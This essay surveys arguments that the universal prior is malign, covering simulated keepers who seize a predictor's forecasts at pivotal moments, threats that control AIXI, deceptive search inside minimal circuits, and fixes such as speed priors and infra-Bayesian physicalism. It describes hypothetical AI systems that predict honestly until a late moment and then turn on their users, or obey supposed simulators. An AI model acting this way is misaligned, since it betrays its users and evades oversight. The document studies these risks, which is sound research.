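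Suppose this hypothesis gives a 10% chance of interference at each pivotal moment. Each uneventful moment then multiplies the keepers' odds by 0.9, so a lead of 8 to 1 disappears after 20 such moments. If the chance is 1%, the lead lasts for 207 moments. But the belief also does less damage, because the keepers can then shift the forecast by at most about one percentage point at any one moment, compared with 88 in the worked example.

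The worst case is a hypothesis in which the keepers certainly do nothing at the first 99 pivotal moments and almost certainly interfere at the hundredth. Seeing no interference at the first 99 is then no evidence against it. A commenter on *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* expected attackers to prefer hypotheses like this, which diverge from the truth only late, so that users can't protect themselves just by watching for a long time first.

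A late date takes bits to specify, which is the basis of Wyeth's argument that pivotal moments with short descriptions eventually become rare. Hutter had already proved something similar without any keepers. Consider a predictor that has seen nothing but ones. After $n$ of them, its probability that the next bit is a zero is, up to a constant factor,

$$2^{-K(n)}$$

where $K(n)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints the number $n$. For most $n$ this is at most $1/n$, so the predictor soon stops worrying. But it jumps whenever $n$ has a short description. If each one stands for a sunrise, the ideal predictor is more afraid of doom on day $2^{20}$ than on an ordinary day of about the same size.

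Hutter admits that this looks odd but doesn't find it completely absurd, since people expected major software problems on 1 January 2000. The probabilities of a zero also have a finite sum over all $n$, so the jumps cannot be both large and frequent. If nobody knows how many sunrises there were before the record began, averaging over the possibilities smooths out the jumps.

The last point helps less against keepers, who can decide when to interfere based on what is happening instead of on position in the sequence. "The day the users ask which plan to follow" may have a short description however late it comes in the sequence. The finite sum still helps, because the same weight cannot support a confident prediction of interference at an unlimited number of moments, but it doesn't give a date by which the users are safe.

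### Restarted simulations

Wei Dai's reply to Wyeth, quoted in Wyeth's post, is that the failures may never accumulate as evidence against being in a simulation. Shortly after a simulation's intervention, whoever is running it can stop it and start another from the latest history without interference. The new copy of the predictor has the same memories of uneventful moments as the real one, even if it has existed for only a second. Remembering a hundred pivotal moments without interference is therefore no evidence of being real, and Wei Dai concludes that the simulations' combined weight doesn't decline relative to the real world's over time.

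This reply works for a predictor that gives equal probability to all machines with the same history. At every pivotal moment there can be a trillion new copies with the right memories, so the odds return to a trillion to one and the predictor makes the same mistake again. This resembles what Christiano, in his comments on Arbital, calls the strong regime, in which a system that is, say, 99.999% sure it is simulated may make tens of thousands of errors. He regards that as a failure of learning, because we would hope that a system that had predicted interference a hundred times and seen none could learn the general principle that it isn't in a simulation. He blames the rule that gives all observers equal probability.

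Restarting a simulation doesn't give the keepers new weight in the universal prior. A program has to reproduce the record from the first bit, including the quiet moments, so every restarted copy was among the predictor's hypotheses from the beginning, with its weight already fixed. Wyeth notes that a complete description of a simulation also needs a pointer to the moment of intervention.

Suppose, for illustration, that the copies altered at pivotal moment number $k$ have a share of

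$$\frac{1}{k(k+1)}$$

of the keepers' weight. These shares are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and they add up to one. After $n$ moments without interference, the copies still in contention have $1/(n+1)$ of the original weight. Keepers who started at 8 to 1 are level with the ordinary hypothesis after 7 moments and at 0.08 to 1 after 99, the same odds that a single confident failure produced in the sealed room.

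Dividing the weight more evenly would slow the decline. If the keepers spread their weight evenly over the first million moments, a thousand moments without an intervention would remove only a thousandth of it, although each forecast would also shift by only about a millionth. The shares have a finite sum however they are divided, so the part that still predicts an intervention must eventually shrink toward zero. Restarts can therefore delay this kind of predictor's learning but cannot prevent it.

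Christiano adds that the universal prior competes with every predictor, including some quite simple ones that reject the simulation argument. People might disagree about whether the probability of being in a simulation is 50% or 99.999%, but he hopes they can agree that it doesn't have more than twenty nines. A commenter on the same page asks whether the belief is an error if somebody really is running a million copies, since a safeguard that removes only false beliefs would leave a true one in place. That is a fair objection to relying on such a safeguard, but the users of the one real predictor would still get a wrong forecast.

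### Systems that choose actions

A pure predictor that believes it is in a simulation reports the data it expects the simulators to supply. It does not try to gain rewards or avoid punishments. A system that chooses actions for their consequences may instead do what it thinks the simulators want. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) argues that a system with this belief would have an incentive to cooperate with the simulators' goals, because they could turn it off.

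The strength of the incentive depends on what the system values. If it wants as many resources as possible, it may ignore small simulations, where there is little to gain, for the same reason that Matolcsi would refuse the \$100 bet. *Achilles Heels* mentions an alternative, a "satiable" objective, which the system can nearly maximize. A system with such an objective might get almost everything it wants even in a small simulation, so it has less reason to act as if it were in the real world.

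Some people have hoped to use this incentive to protect themselves. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces the idea to a 2007 post by Rolf Nelson on SL4, an early discussion forum about advanced AI. Nelson imagined a friendly AI that would influence a hostile one by simulating it. The idea later appeared in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* under the name "anthropic capture".

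A system that obeys its supposed keepers tests their promises but not their threats. Suppose the odds are again 8 to 1 in favor of the keeper hypothesis, which gives a 0.99 probability that the system will be rewarded for performing some action X. If the system performs X and no reward comes, the odds fall to 0.08 to 1, and the next promise is much less persuasive. Now suppose the hypothesis instead predicts punishment for anything other than X. If the system performs X and nothing happens, as both hypotheses predicted, the odds stay at 8 to 1, even after a thousand more days of obedience. Wyeth told a commenter that threats may stay credible for longer than incentives because a threat might be carried out only "off policy", meaning after actions the system doesn't take.

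The commenter also pointed out that if the keepers ask for something irreversible, such as handing over all power before the reward arrives, the system may discover a broken promise too late to do anything about it.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that a threat can control AIXI, the idealized reward-seeking agent, in this way. Take any computable policy $\pi$, meaning a rule that fixes an action for every history, and any universal mixture $\xi$ of environments. Define a new environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$, and gives zero reward forever once it deviates. Then build a new mixture,

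$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

This is still a universal mixture, because every environment keeps some weight. $\nu$ and $\xi$ give every observation the same probability while the agent follows $\pi$, so their relative weights never change during that time. The threat keeps $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ of the weight, and everything else keeps $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$.

With $\varepsilon$ at 0.05 and rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent is about 95% sure of the threat. It expects a value of at most 0.048 from deviating, even if deviation would bring the maximum reward in a world without the threat. It will therefore follow $\pi$ whenever it expects more than 0.05 from doing so, however foolish $\pi$ is. Leike and Hutter call this belief the dogmatic prior. Although AIXI learns to predict the value of what it does, it generally doesn't learn to predict the value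 of what it never tries.

Leike and Hutter's theorem shows that if a threat like the keepers' ever has enough weight, more experience of obeying it will not lead the agent to stop. The theorem itself doesn't involve keepers. They obtain the prior by deliberately choosing a bad universal machine, so the result doesn't show that keepers' threats would have much weight on a reasonable one.

The standard remedy is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that methods such as Thompson sampling can reduce the problem. An agent using this method draws one of its hypotheses at random, in proportion to their weights, and acts for a while as if it were true. With the figures above, about one draw in 21 would pick an environment without the threat, and the agent might then deviate. This works well if the threat is empty, because the agent finds out that nothing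 happens, but if the threat is real, the first test brings zero reward forever. The agent's experience before that test is the same in both cases.

The same problem can arise with a pure predictor if people use its forecasts to make decisions. Suppose humanity trusts Matolcsi's Oracle and gives in to the aliens instead of going to war. Ten years later, people can check the forecast about giving in, but by avoiding war they have lost the chance to check the forecast about war. If that forecast was false, the error adds nothing to the predictor's loss. A commenter on Wyeth's post also noted that an agent in the prior could make false predictions about counterfactuals that people are unlikely to choose.

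## Whether limits on computation remove the problem

Predicting what a person in a sealed room will write should not require computing a galaxy. The keepers' program computes at least that much, but the universal prior penalizes only the program's length. An obvious repair is to penalize running time as well. In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Taylor describes the hope that the predictor would then concentrate on the person and the room, since it should be possible to predict humans well without thinking about aliens.

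### The speed prior

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a prior of this kind in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) and devoted a later paper to it, *The Speed Prior* (2002). He starts from a procedure that runs every program in phases. In phase $i$, each program of $\ell \leq i$ bits gets $2^{i-\ell}$ steps, so in phase 20 a 10-bit program gets 1,024 steps and a 15-bit program gets 32. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before, and Schmidhuber gives it half the weight, so all the strings that take more than $t$ steps to compute have a combined probability of roughly $1/t$.

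Schmidhuber meant the speed prior as a prior over universes. He imagined a "Great Programmer" with limited resources who runs every possible universe in the most efficient way, and argued that observers should expect to find themselves in one that takes little time to compute. He predicted that apparently random events, such as the decay of a neutron, come from a short and fast pseudorandom generator. He motivated the prior by supposing that someone is computing our universe, not by wanting to stop predictors from believing in simulations.

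Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study a variant with a simpler formula:

$$S(x) = \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

The sum covers the programs $p$ that print something beginning with $x$, and $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps $p$ takes to print $x$. Doubling the running time halves a program's weight, just as an extra bit does, so $t$ steps cost $\log_2 t$ bits. (Schmidhuber's original version is the same sum, up to a constant factor, with the length counted twice.)

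Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, estimates that our universe has performed at most $10^{120}$ elementary operations since it began, and that a quantum computer would need at least that many to simulate it. A program that takes $10^{120}$ steps pays

$$\log_2 10^{120} = 120 \times 3.322 \approx 399 \text{ bits}$$

This is about as much as 50 characters of text.

The ordinary hypothesis incurs a similar penalty if its program runs the universe from the beginning and then finds the sensor. The dispute therefore depends on the ratio between the two running times. If the keepers' program takes a million times as many steps, its penalty is 20 bits larger. In the earlier comparison, Christiano's guess put the keepers 40 to 60 bits ahead, and they would lose that lead only if their program took between a trillion and a quintillion times as long. The extra penalty is even smaller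 for keepers who run a zoo in our own universe's future. If they act when the universe is ten times its present age, and the number of steps grows in proportion to its age, the extra penalty is about 3 bits.

The penalty does make it less useful for keepers to wait for a round-numbered moment such as tick $10^{100}$. That moment has a short description, but a program that runs long enough to reach it now incurs a penalty of at least 332 bits.

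A logarithmic penalty is also too mild to make the predictor favor a local model. Suppose that a model of only the person and the room takes $10^{25}$ steps. Its penalty is 83 bits, 316 fewer than for running the universe. But it has to describe that particular person directly, memories included, and nobody could do that in 316 extra bits, which is about 40 characters. If the full simulation needs only a few hundred bits for physics and a pointer, the predictor still gives it far more weight.

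The result is very different on an ordinary computer, which has no known fast method for simulating quantum systems in general. The obvious method takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of quantum bits. Lloyd estimates that the matter in the universe amounts to about $10^{90}$ quantum bits, so the penalty would be about $10^{90}$ bits. No full simulation of a universe like ours, with or without keepers, could then compete, so the contest would be among approximations.

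### What the speed prior guarantees

The proof of the total-loss bound carries over with one extra term. For every program $p$ that prints the record,

$$-\log_2 S(x) \;\leq\; \ell(p) + \log_2 t(p,x)$$

If a 300-bit program takes $n^3$ steps to print $n$ bits, its running time adds 60 bits to the bound over a million predictions, for a total of 360. Filan and colleagues study deterministic sequences that some program can print in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the sequence's length. They prove that the number of errors a predictor using their prior makes on any such sequence grows only logarithmically with its length. They prove the same for Schmidhuber's version of the prior, but their guarantee for random sequences covers only their own version.

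They also prove that if one program prints the record in $n^3$ steps, programs that take $n^4$ or more eventually contribute a negligible share of the total. A keepers' program that slowed down this much would lose another bit each time the record doubled in length. But keepers who have already computed the record can broadcast it at a steady rate. Their program may then be slower than the ordinary one by only a fixed factor, in which case it would lose only a fixed number of bits, however long the record.

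Neither version is practical. Filan and colleagues give methods for approximating both, which take up to exponential time for Schmidhuber's prior and up to doubly exponential time for their own. Faster methods may exist, but a version of Putnam's argument shows that none can run in polynomial time for either prior.

### Steeper penalties

A penalty of a fixed fraction of a bit per step would be much harsher. Cohen tried this in an early design for his unambitious agent. If each step multiplies a program's weight by 0.999, a model that takes $10^{15}$ steps loses about 1.4 trillion bits, so it seems that only fast models could keep any significant weight.

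Christiano found a way around Cohen's penalty, which applied to the time a model took to run but not to the time a program took to write the model down. A short program could therefore work out the physics, compute the predictions for the first $N$ rounds in advance, and store them in a table. Reading the table takes almost no time, and the program needs only a few more bits to specify $N$. The penalty would start to matter only when $N$ was larger than any number that a program of about a trillion bits could specify. Such an $N$ is far larger than any physical quantity, so in practice the penalty had no effect.

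Cohen accepted this and proposed penalizing all of the running time. He still put the chance that goal-directed agents would dominate his original prior at about one in five, which he considered very high for this purpose. He later replaced the time penalty with a memory penalty.

### Reasoning about a zoo without running one

Taylor doubts that a speed prior would help even if it counted every step, because a hypothesis about a zoo need not compute the zoo. A short, fast program could contain the laws of physics and a general method of reasoning, and use them to estimate how likely it is that a planet like Earth is in a zoo. Taylor suggests a method similar to a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns sensible probabilities to mathematical claims before it can prove them.

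The penalty depends on how long the program reasons, not on the size of what it reasons about. A program that reasons for $10^{20}$ steps incurs a 66-bit penalty, whether it concludes that Earth is in a zoo or that Earth is untouched. It can reason about a universe without simulating it, just as astronomers estimate the number of stars in a galaxy without simulating any of them. Kosoy's Holy One also needed only rough statistics about other universes.

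A reader challenged this in the first comment under Taylor's post, asking whether the reasoner would still have to simulate the aliens to know what the data will be. The reader also couldn't see how an Earth where aliens control the sensor would ever get more weight than one they leave alone, unless many possible zoos with similar weights added up.

The second part has a fairly good answer. A reasoner that estimates proportions can consider all the possible zoos together, as a pollster can estimate a vote without identifying each voter. Whether the zoos then outweigh the natural Earth depends on how the reasoner weights them, and choosing those weights raises the earlier difficulties about copies and pointers again.

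The first part has more force, and how much depends on the question. In the earlier example, the ordinary hypothesis predicted plan A with certainty, and confident knowledge of the keepers' aims reduced A's probability to 12%. Suppose instead that the reasoner is 80% sure of an intervention but thinks the keepers only slightly more likely to want B than A, by 55% to 45%. Then A gets

$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.45 = 0.56$$

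The forecast is much less informative, but it still favours A. To serve the keepers better, the reasoner has to learn more about them, which takes more steps. To write a page of manipulative text, it needs far more than a rough idea of the keepers' values, because it has to produce the actual words. Abstract reasoning can therefore distort a probability quite easily, but producing a detailed message takes much more computation.

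### Why a fast model might contain a reasoner

Christiano gave Cohen a further reason to expect reasoners in a speed prior. The laws of physics may be short, but a model that predicts quickly has to use approximations and rules of thumb, which take many bits to write down. If the laws take 1,000 bits and a good fast approximation takes a million, a program that contains the approximation is penalized for all million bits. A program that contains the laws and a capable reasoner can derive the approximation, so it is penalized only for the laws, the reasoner and the time spent on the derivation. Scientists do something similar when they derive a quick method from a theory instead of testing every possible method against the data.

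Cohen replied that this argument supports programs that do science, but not programs that do science and later turn on their users. The second kind should be longer, because it must also encode that later behavior. He also thought a mechanical search might find the approximation without any reasoner. Christiano answered that an exhaustive search would be far too slow to keep any weight in the speed prior, and asked for a better search procedure that no goal-directed reasoner would beat on length or speed. Cohen had no specific algorithm to offer, but pointed out that many powerful algorithms have short descriptions.

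Cohen's point about length is stronger here than it was against evolved keepers. Evolved keepers' aims develop from simple physics and need no code, but a time penalty counts against programs that run long enough for evolution to occur. A reasoner written directly into the program must have its goal written in too, and "predict these data" is presumably as short as most. But a great many other goals would lead a reasoner to predict accurately for now and interfere later, and their weights add up, though nobody has counted them. Christiano thought the only good arguments for Cohen's side applied in the limit where the prior favors fast programs regardless of their length.

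### Keepers with less computing power than the predictor

A limit on computation also restricts what keepers can find out. *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like* quotes Christiano's original account, which suggests that with enough computing power keepers could find users of Solomonoff's method by literal simulation. Nostalgebraist objects that they would find only people who use a computable method.

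People with a decision to make can't wait for a program to run through the history of a universe, so their methods will give the keepers' program very little weight. Nostalgebraist concludes that keepers can't influence the practical methods they are able to reason about, and can't reason about the universal prior well enough to use the influence they have over it.

Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* is relevant to one part of this, the slowdown when a universe simulates a predictor that simulates the same universe. He notes that nested simulations need not become dramatically slower. If the $n$th moment of a universe takes time proportional to $n$ to compute, its inhabitants can run all possible universes as fast as the original program does, apart from a constant factor. But a constant-factor slowdown is enough for nostalgebraist's argument. If the factor is 1,000, keepers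 in year 10 billion of their universe are watching a copy of year 10 million, and the copy never catches up.

The commenter who compared keepers to experts advising a government replied that algorithms for the same problem often differ enormously in efficiency, and that a malign hypothesis only has to be more efficient than the search that contains it. The commenter also argued that some good methods of induction don't favour speed, since physicists accept theories without asking how long an exact simulation would take.

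An exhaustive search certainly has this gap in efficiency. Suppose the predictor tries every program of up to 300 bits and gives each one $T$ steps. There are about $4 \times 10^{90}$ such programs, so the whole search may take up to $4 \times 10^{90}$ times as long as any program in it. Almost all of those programs print rubbish, and the search soon discards them. Once the search has used the record to single out one good program, that program alone predicts about as well as the entire mixture. An agent that wants to keep its weight needs to predict the record and recognize an important decision, and it can do both without knowing what the discarded programs did.

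Nostalgebraist suspects that if one element of a search could reason well enough to steer it, people could consult that element and skip the rest of the search. A predictor that puts nearly all its weight on one program is already consulting one element, but its users still need the search to find that program, and they don't know what the program contains.

A better predictor might not have this gap. The commenter agreed that if a method of induction used computation as efficiently as possible, no agent inside it could predict better than the alternatives. An agent also has to use some steps for its own plans, so it would predict less well than an equally skilled program that only predicts. The methods people actually build are not that efficient, so this argument describes a goal for future methods and doesn't show that current ones avoid the problem.

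Self-reference is harder to settle. A chess program has to model an opponent who is modelling the program, and so on. The commenter noted that crude assumptions about the deeper levels work quite well, even the assumption that moves are random. Another participant imagined several geometers, each with different measurements of the same pyramid. One geometer can work out, without modelling anybody's mind, who has enough information to find the pyramid's volume.

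A sceptic answered that the keepers' situation is closer to time travel. If they can see a prediction of their own message, they can send a different one, which makes any definite prediction wrong. A known fix is the reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it, and answers at random when any definite answer would make itself false. The sceptic expected messages sent this way to be noise. The commenter replied that if there are $2^{100}$ possible actions and only two of them are consistent with their own prediction, the keepers have still conveyed 99 of the 100 bits. Both agreed that the question needed a proper mathematical model, which neither of them had.

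### Programs with a length limit and a time limit

The argument about keepers doesn't depend on an uncomputable prior, since a finite list of programs could also include clever agents. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* prefers to think about this finite case, in which the predictor considers all programs of exactly $N$ bits, gives them equal weight, and stops each one after $T$ steps.

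Equal weights still favor short explanations. Suppose $N$ is 1,000 and a good program needs only 300 bits. If the machine ignores whatever follows a complete program, the remaining 700 bits can be anything, so $2^{700}$ of the $2^{1000}$ programs on the list behave identically. Their combined weight is $2^{-300}$, as in the universal prior. The total-loss bound therefore still holds, and the predictor loses at most 300 bits more than this program does. Such a bound holds for every program that respects both limits, and it depends only loosely on the choice of machine.

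Another commenter pointed out that a time limit will usually exclude our own universe as a hypothesis, because simulating it takes so much computation. If $T$ is $10^{30}$, no program can perform $10^{120}$ steps. The limit also excludes most keepers who have to evolve, unless life can arise in a much smaller universe. But it rules out the ordinary hypothesis in the form the predictor's users had in mind, the laws of physics plus a sensor. The predictor instead finds some efficient program that fits the data, and the commenter thought this might well be another learning algorithm.

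The first commenter doubted it, because a learning algorithm that runs some program is almost never the shortest way to write that program. The second replied that a description of even a moderately complex world can be longer than a description of a learner. Both can be right at different times. Suppose a learner can be described in 2,000 bits and a full model of the world in a million. The full model starts 998,000 bits behind and catches up only as the learner makes errors that the model avoids. If the record doesn't contain that much evidence, the learner stays ahead. However, a learner with the same starting assumptions as the predictor only repeats the predictor's search with 2,000 extra bits in front. To take over, a learner needs assumptions that suit the world better than the predictor's do.

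The critic asks why such a learner's hypotheses should generalize well, avoid self-fulfilling predictions, or lack goals of their own if nobody intends them to describe reality. The first commenter answered with the loss bound, but as the sealed room showed, that bound still allows a well-timed disastrous answer. The time limit makes agents less likely by excluding most of the universes in which they could evolve, but they could still evolve in the universes that fit within it.

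The bound also assumes that programs do nothing except output predictions. One participant noted that on a real computer, a program might tamper with the hardware that runs it.

### The smallest circuit

Christiano has asked whether the problem would disappear if we selected only for computational efficiency. Specifically, he asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves some problem could contain an agent that performs well only for its own reasons and would act differently in other conditions. A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates without loops. A program can repeat one short instruction a billion times, but a circuit needs separate gates for each repetition. A circuit with few gates therefore does little computation, so selecting for small circuits does not favor short descriptions of long calculations.

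He suspects that the smallest circuit that predicts well wouldn't contain an agent that chooses whether to do so. Suppose a circuit contains an agent that reasons about its situation and decides to predict well. We could remove that reasoning and wire in the decision. The new circuit would be smaller, and the agent could never decide otherwise, so the original circuit wasn't the smallest.

This argument is persuasive but hard to turn into a proof. The agent's reasoning about its own interests may be so entangled with its useful work that nobody could find the part to remove, especially in a cryptographically scrambled circuit. A proof would have to show that a smaller circuit exists without showing how to build it. It would also have to define the kind of agent we want to exclude, which Christiano named as the first difficulty.

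One commenter proposed a counterexample in which we train a circuit to predict an opponent's moves in a series of games, so the circuit contains a model of an adversary. The commenter admitted that this may seem unfair, because we asked for a model of an adversary, and added assumptions to meet the objection. The later games differ from the training games, and the opponent knows this. During training, the opponent therefore imitates a different agent, which picks a strategy whose best reply is easy to punish. The smallest accurate circuit then contains that agent, and we win the training games but lose the later ones. In the sealed room, such an opponent corresponds to a dishonest person, not to keepers.

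Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, gives a more general argument in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). He agrees that a deceptive program spends extra time checking whether its training is over, so a preference for speed should count against it. But the fastest way to solve a varied set of tasks may be to search for a good policy and then run it, and the preference for speed does not apply to the policy the search finds.

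For example, each task might supply a set of labelled images and ask for the label of a new one. People solve such tasks by training a model on the supplied images, and the smallest circuit might do the same. Suppose it does, and that for at least one task the training produces a model with goals of its own. Hubinger combines all the tasks into one large task that begins by presenting one of them. The smallest circuit that reaches a given average score on the set is also the smallest that reaches it on the combined task. So the smallest circuit for this one task sometimes finds and runs a deceptive model.

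As a commenter noticed, the formal part of this proof doesn't use any properties of deception or the assumption that the circuit performs a search. It shows that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks misbehaves on one of them, then the smallest circuit for some single task also misbehaves. That step is almost routine, so the argument depends on whether the fastest solution would be a search and whether that search would find a deceptive policy.

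Another commenter doubted the first of these. He or she argued that people use machine learning because they don't know how to write a direct solution, but the smallest circuit is the best one that exists, whether or not anyone could find it. That circuit could store the right policy for each task in a table and skip the search. Hubinger answered that a table grows with every task, while a learning algorithm doesn't. If a search takes a trillion gates and each stored answer takes a million, the table is smaller for fewer than a million tasks and larger for more. He also gave the example of minimizing an arbitrary convex (bowl-shaped) function, which has no false bottoms, so following the slope downhill would be hard to beat. The commenter agreed that a table would fail there, but still expected good rules of thumb to be faster than any general search.

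A table of the past record can be very fast, but it gives no reason to expect one next bit rather than another. A useful predictor has to generalize, and Kosoy claimed that any powerful reasoner needs simplicity to do that. On Hubinger's argument, *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* makes the related point that a fast learner tends to solve each problem with the simplest solution it can find, so a preference for speed in the outer system can turn into a preference for simplicity inside it.

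Christiano called the argument a reasonably convincing negative answer to his question. He then asked the narrower question of whether the search for small circuits could ever itself cause the deception, or whether some other search is always responsible. If another search is always responsible, there might still be a way to penalize computation at every level. Hubinger calls this the problem of "forwarding the guarantee". It would require an objective that makes the smallest circuit search only for other smallest circuits, and he leaves open whether one exists.

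## Giving the predictor an account of its own place in the world

A penalty on computation changes how much weight each program gets, but the programs still describe only a stream of data. They don't specify that the stream comes from a sensor on a computer that people built and will consult about important decisions. Naturalized induction would give the predictor this information from the start. Keepers could still exist, control their channels and know which predictions matter, so most of Christiano's premises would hold. But they would gain less by working out what data people feed to such predictors, because the ordinary hypothesis would no longer need extra bits to specify the same facts.

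Nobody has a complete method of this kind. The existing proposals save different bits, and so they leave the keepers with different advantages.

### A cheap reference to the predictor's own code

A commenter on *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* suggested letting hypotheses refer to the predictor's own source code using only a few bits. A hypothesis could then consist of the laws of physics and an instruction to find a place where this code is running and read its input. Otherwise, the hypothesis would have to contain the code in full. If the code took 10 kilobytes, that would add about 80,000 bits, and hypotheses that locate a sensor this way would have practically no weight in the universal prior.

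We can add the allowance to the earlier comparison, which used Christiano's guess about the keepers' weight. The ordinary hypothesis needed 50 bits to specify that its data matter for a decision. Suppose again that 30 of these pick out the sensors of predictors and 20 narrow those down to sensors used for important decisions. The hypothesis also needed 20 to 30 bits, say 25, to specify which version of the prior the predictor uses. The source code includes the universal machine, so a reference to the code replaces both these 25 bits and the 30 that pick out sensors. If the reference and the search instruction together take 10 bits, the totals are as follows.

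| Bits for the ordinary hypothesis | Without the allowance | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a predictor's sensor | 30 | 10 |
| Which version of the prior it uses | 25 | 0 |
| An important decision | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 75 | 30 |

By the same guess, the keepers' hypothesis takes about 25 bits, so their lead falls from 50 bits, a factor of about a quadrillion, to 5 bits, a factor of 32. The keepers can use the reference too, because their simulation runs the same code, but it saves them few bits because they already have a short channel. The 20 bits for importance remain because the code doesn't show what a forecast is for, and the same program may predict rainfall on most days and the outcome of a war on one.

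The commenter would also let hypotheses refer to a model of physics using few bits. Both kinds of hypothesis have to pick out this universe, so this gives the ordinary one an advantage only if the keepers' hypothesis can't use the same reference. If the keepers pick one universe at random and imitate it, the reference doesn't shorten their hypothesis. If they imitate many universes, a program can use the reference to find the right imitation.

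A predictor that is 5 bits behind still gives the keepers' forecast a probability of 97%. The commenter meant the allowance only to bring the two probabilities into the same range, so that some other method could deal with the remaining uncertainty, for instance by acting cautiously wherever the hypotheses disagree. In the comments on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Christiano later estimated that such methods fail if malign hypotheses have more than 99.9999999% of the probability. The ordinary hypothesis must therefore be within about 30 bits of them. On these invented figures, the allowance narrows the gap from too large to small enough.

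The allowance works only for a predictor that has source code. Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, note that AIXI, the idealized agent built on the universal prior, has none, because no finite program computes it. A computable predictor can obtain its own code through quining, a standard programming trick. They suggest that measuring description length relative to this code might make Cartesian algorithms reason as if they were part of the physical world.

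### Physics without a bridge rule

Their own theory goes further and removes the output channel, or bridge rule, from the hypotheses. They suspect that this rule takes more bits to specify than the laws of physics. Kosoy and Appel argue that this extra length matters if a rival program predicts equally well and contains keepers. A predictor that needs a 500-bit rule loses at most 500 bits before it has learned the rule, but a 500-bit disadvantage against such a rival means odds of $2^{500}$ to one in the rival's favor, and the data that would separate the two may come very slowly.

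They also give a reason to distrust bridge rules that doesn't involve keepers. Suppose somebody throws a towel over the camera and every pixel goes black. A Cartesian predictor takes seriously the idea that the laws of physics change whenever all the pixels are black, because "all black" is one of the simplest things a camera can show, so specifying that condition takes only a few extra bits. A physicist would dismiss the idea because nothing in the laws of physics singles out this camera.

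In Kosoy and Appel's theory, a hypothesis is a joint belief about the state of the physical universe, described from nobody's point of view, and what every program would output, including programs whose output the agent hasn't worked out. The two are connected. For example, someone who runs a program may not know what number will appear on the screen, but knows it will be the program's output.

A procedure called the bridge transform uses these connections to work out which programs the universe is running, by comparing what the physical world would look like under each possible output. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and the agent has no idea which. A lamp is lit with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.2 if it is 0. These probabilities differ by 0.7, and Kosoy and Appel prove that in a case like this the universe runs the program with probability at least 0.7. If the lamp behaved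 the same way whatever the output, it would give no evidence that the universe was running the program.

The agent locates itself in the world by applying this test to its own code. In Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy describes an agent checking whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The agent first supposes that its code would raise the left arm if given a red room as input, then supposes that it would raise the right arm instead. If the physical universe differs between the two cases, the universe is running the code with that input, so the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room. The hypothesis doesn't have to specify where the camera is, because the camera is whatever supplies the code with its input.

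This undermines Christiano's third premise, in which keepers find a convenient output channel. Kosoy imagines keepers who write the record into something like electron spins, which take far fewer bits to point to than a camera's pixels. She suggests this might save them a hundred bits, but that advantage disappears when hypotheses contain no pointers. The keepers must instead run the agent's own code on the false data.

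They also gain nothing from running it many times. Kosoy asks whether a computer that performs every step twice, to guard against errors, contains two copies of its program, and whether thicker wires would add more copies. She sees no principled place to draw the line, so in this theory the universe either runs the code on a given input or it doesn't. That removes the advantage Taylor's aliens got from building most of the machines with a given history. But even one simulation makes the false data a real possibility.

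In the theory's name, "infra-Bayesian" means that the agent has a set of probability distributions instead of one, and judges each policy by the worst result that any of them allows. An agent can't contain a complete description of a world that contains the agent, so some of its uncertainty has no definite probabilities. The bridge transform also needs such uncertainty, because if the agent were already certain of every program's output, the theory would imply that more or less every program is always running.

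### What Kosoy and Appel prove, and what they hope for

Kosoy and Appel prove that the bridge transform always exists and agrees with the beliefs that went into it, and that a more detailed description of the same universe can only add to what the agent knows about which programs are running. They also show that, for an agent with a sharp boundary between itself and its surroundings, their theory and the conventional one give every policy the same expected loss, provided that nothing simulates the agent on experiences it doesn't have. This is a good test of the mathematics, but it doesn't cover keepers, because the proviso excludes them.

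The 2021 results cover only finite sets of states and programs and give no bound on how much an agent loses while it learns. Kosoy told Filan that some simple bounds should be provable. For example, if a harmless experiment could reveal which universe the agent is in, the agent should do about as well as if it had known from the start. But no such experiment is available if the keepers copy the record faithfully until a pivotal prediction. Kosoy and Appel had also not yet defined a natural equivalent of the universal prior for their hypotheses. A year later, Kosoy reported little progress on the theory's open problems but had found no new flaws in it.

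Although they don't expect the theory to make attacks impossible, they claim that malign hypotheses will no longer be overwhelmingly likely, which should allow a defence based on consensus among hypotheses. The source-code allowance has a similar aim.

Kosoy hopes for more than this. Christiano had objected that keepers would still benefit from concentrating on decisions they can influence. In the table above, that benefit is the 20 bits left after the allowance. Later in the exchange, Kosoy asked what the keepers' hypothesis explains about the laws of physics that the ordinary hypothesis doesn't. If it explains nothing more, it is just a longer hypothesis. Christiano replied that any approach that evaluates policies by their consequences seemed fine to him.

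She also conjectures an agreement theorem. The economist Robert Aumann proved that two people with the same prior can't knowingly disagree about a probability. Cartesian reasoners in effect have different priors, because each one's prior concerns its own experiences. Kosoy suspects that reasoners who give their own viewpoint no special status would reach the same conclusions about the universe they share, so a machine would not believe in keepers unless its users had reason to. But Matolcsi points out that agreement wouldn't be enough, because even an Oracle that takes its users' existence for granted may conclude that it and its users are in a simulation together. Simulating the people of one planet takes few resources compared with what a pivotal decision can affect.

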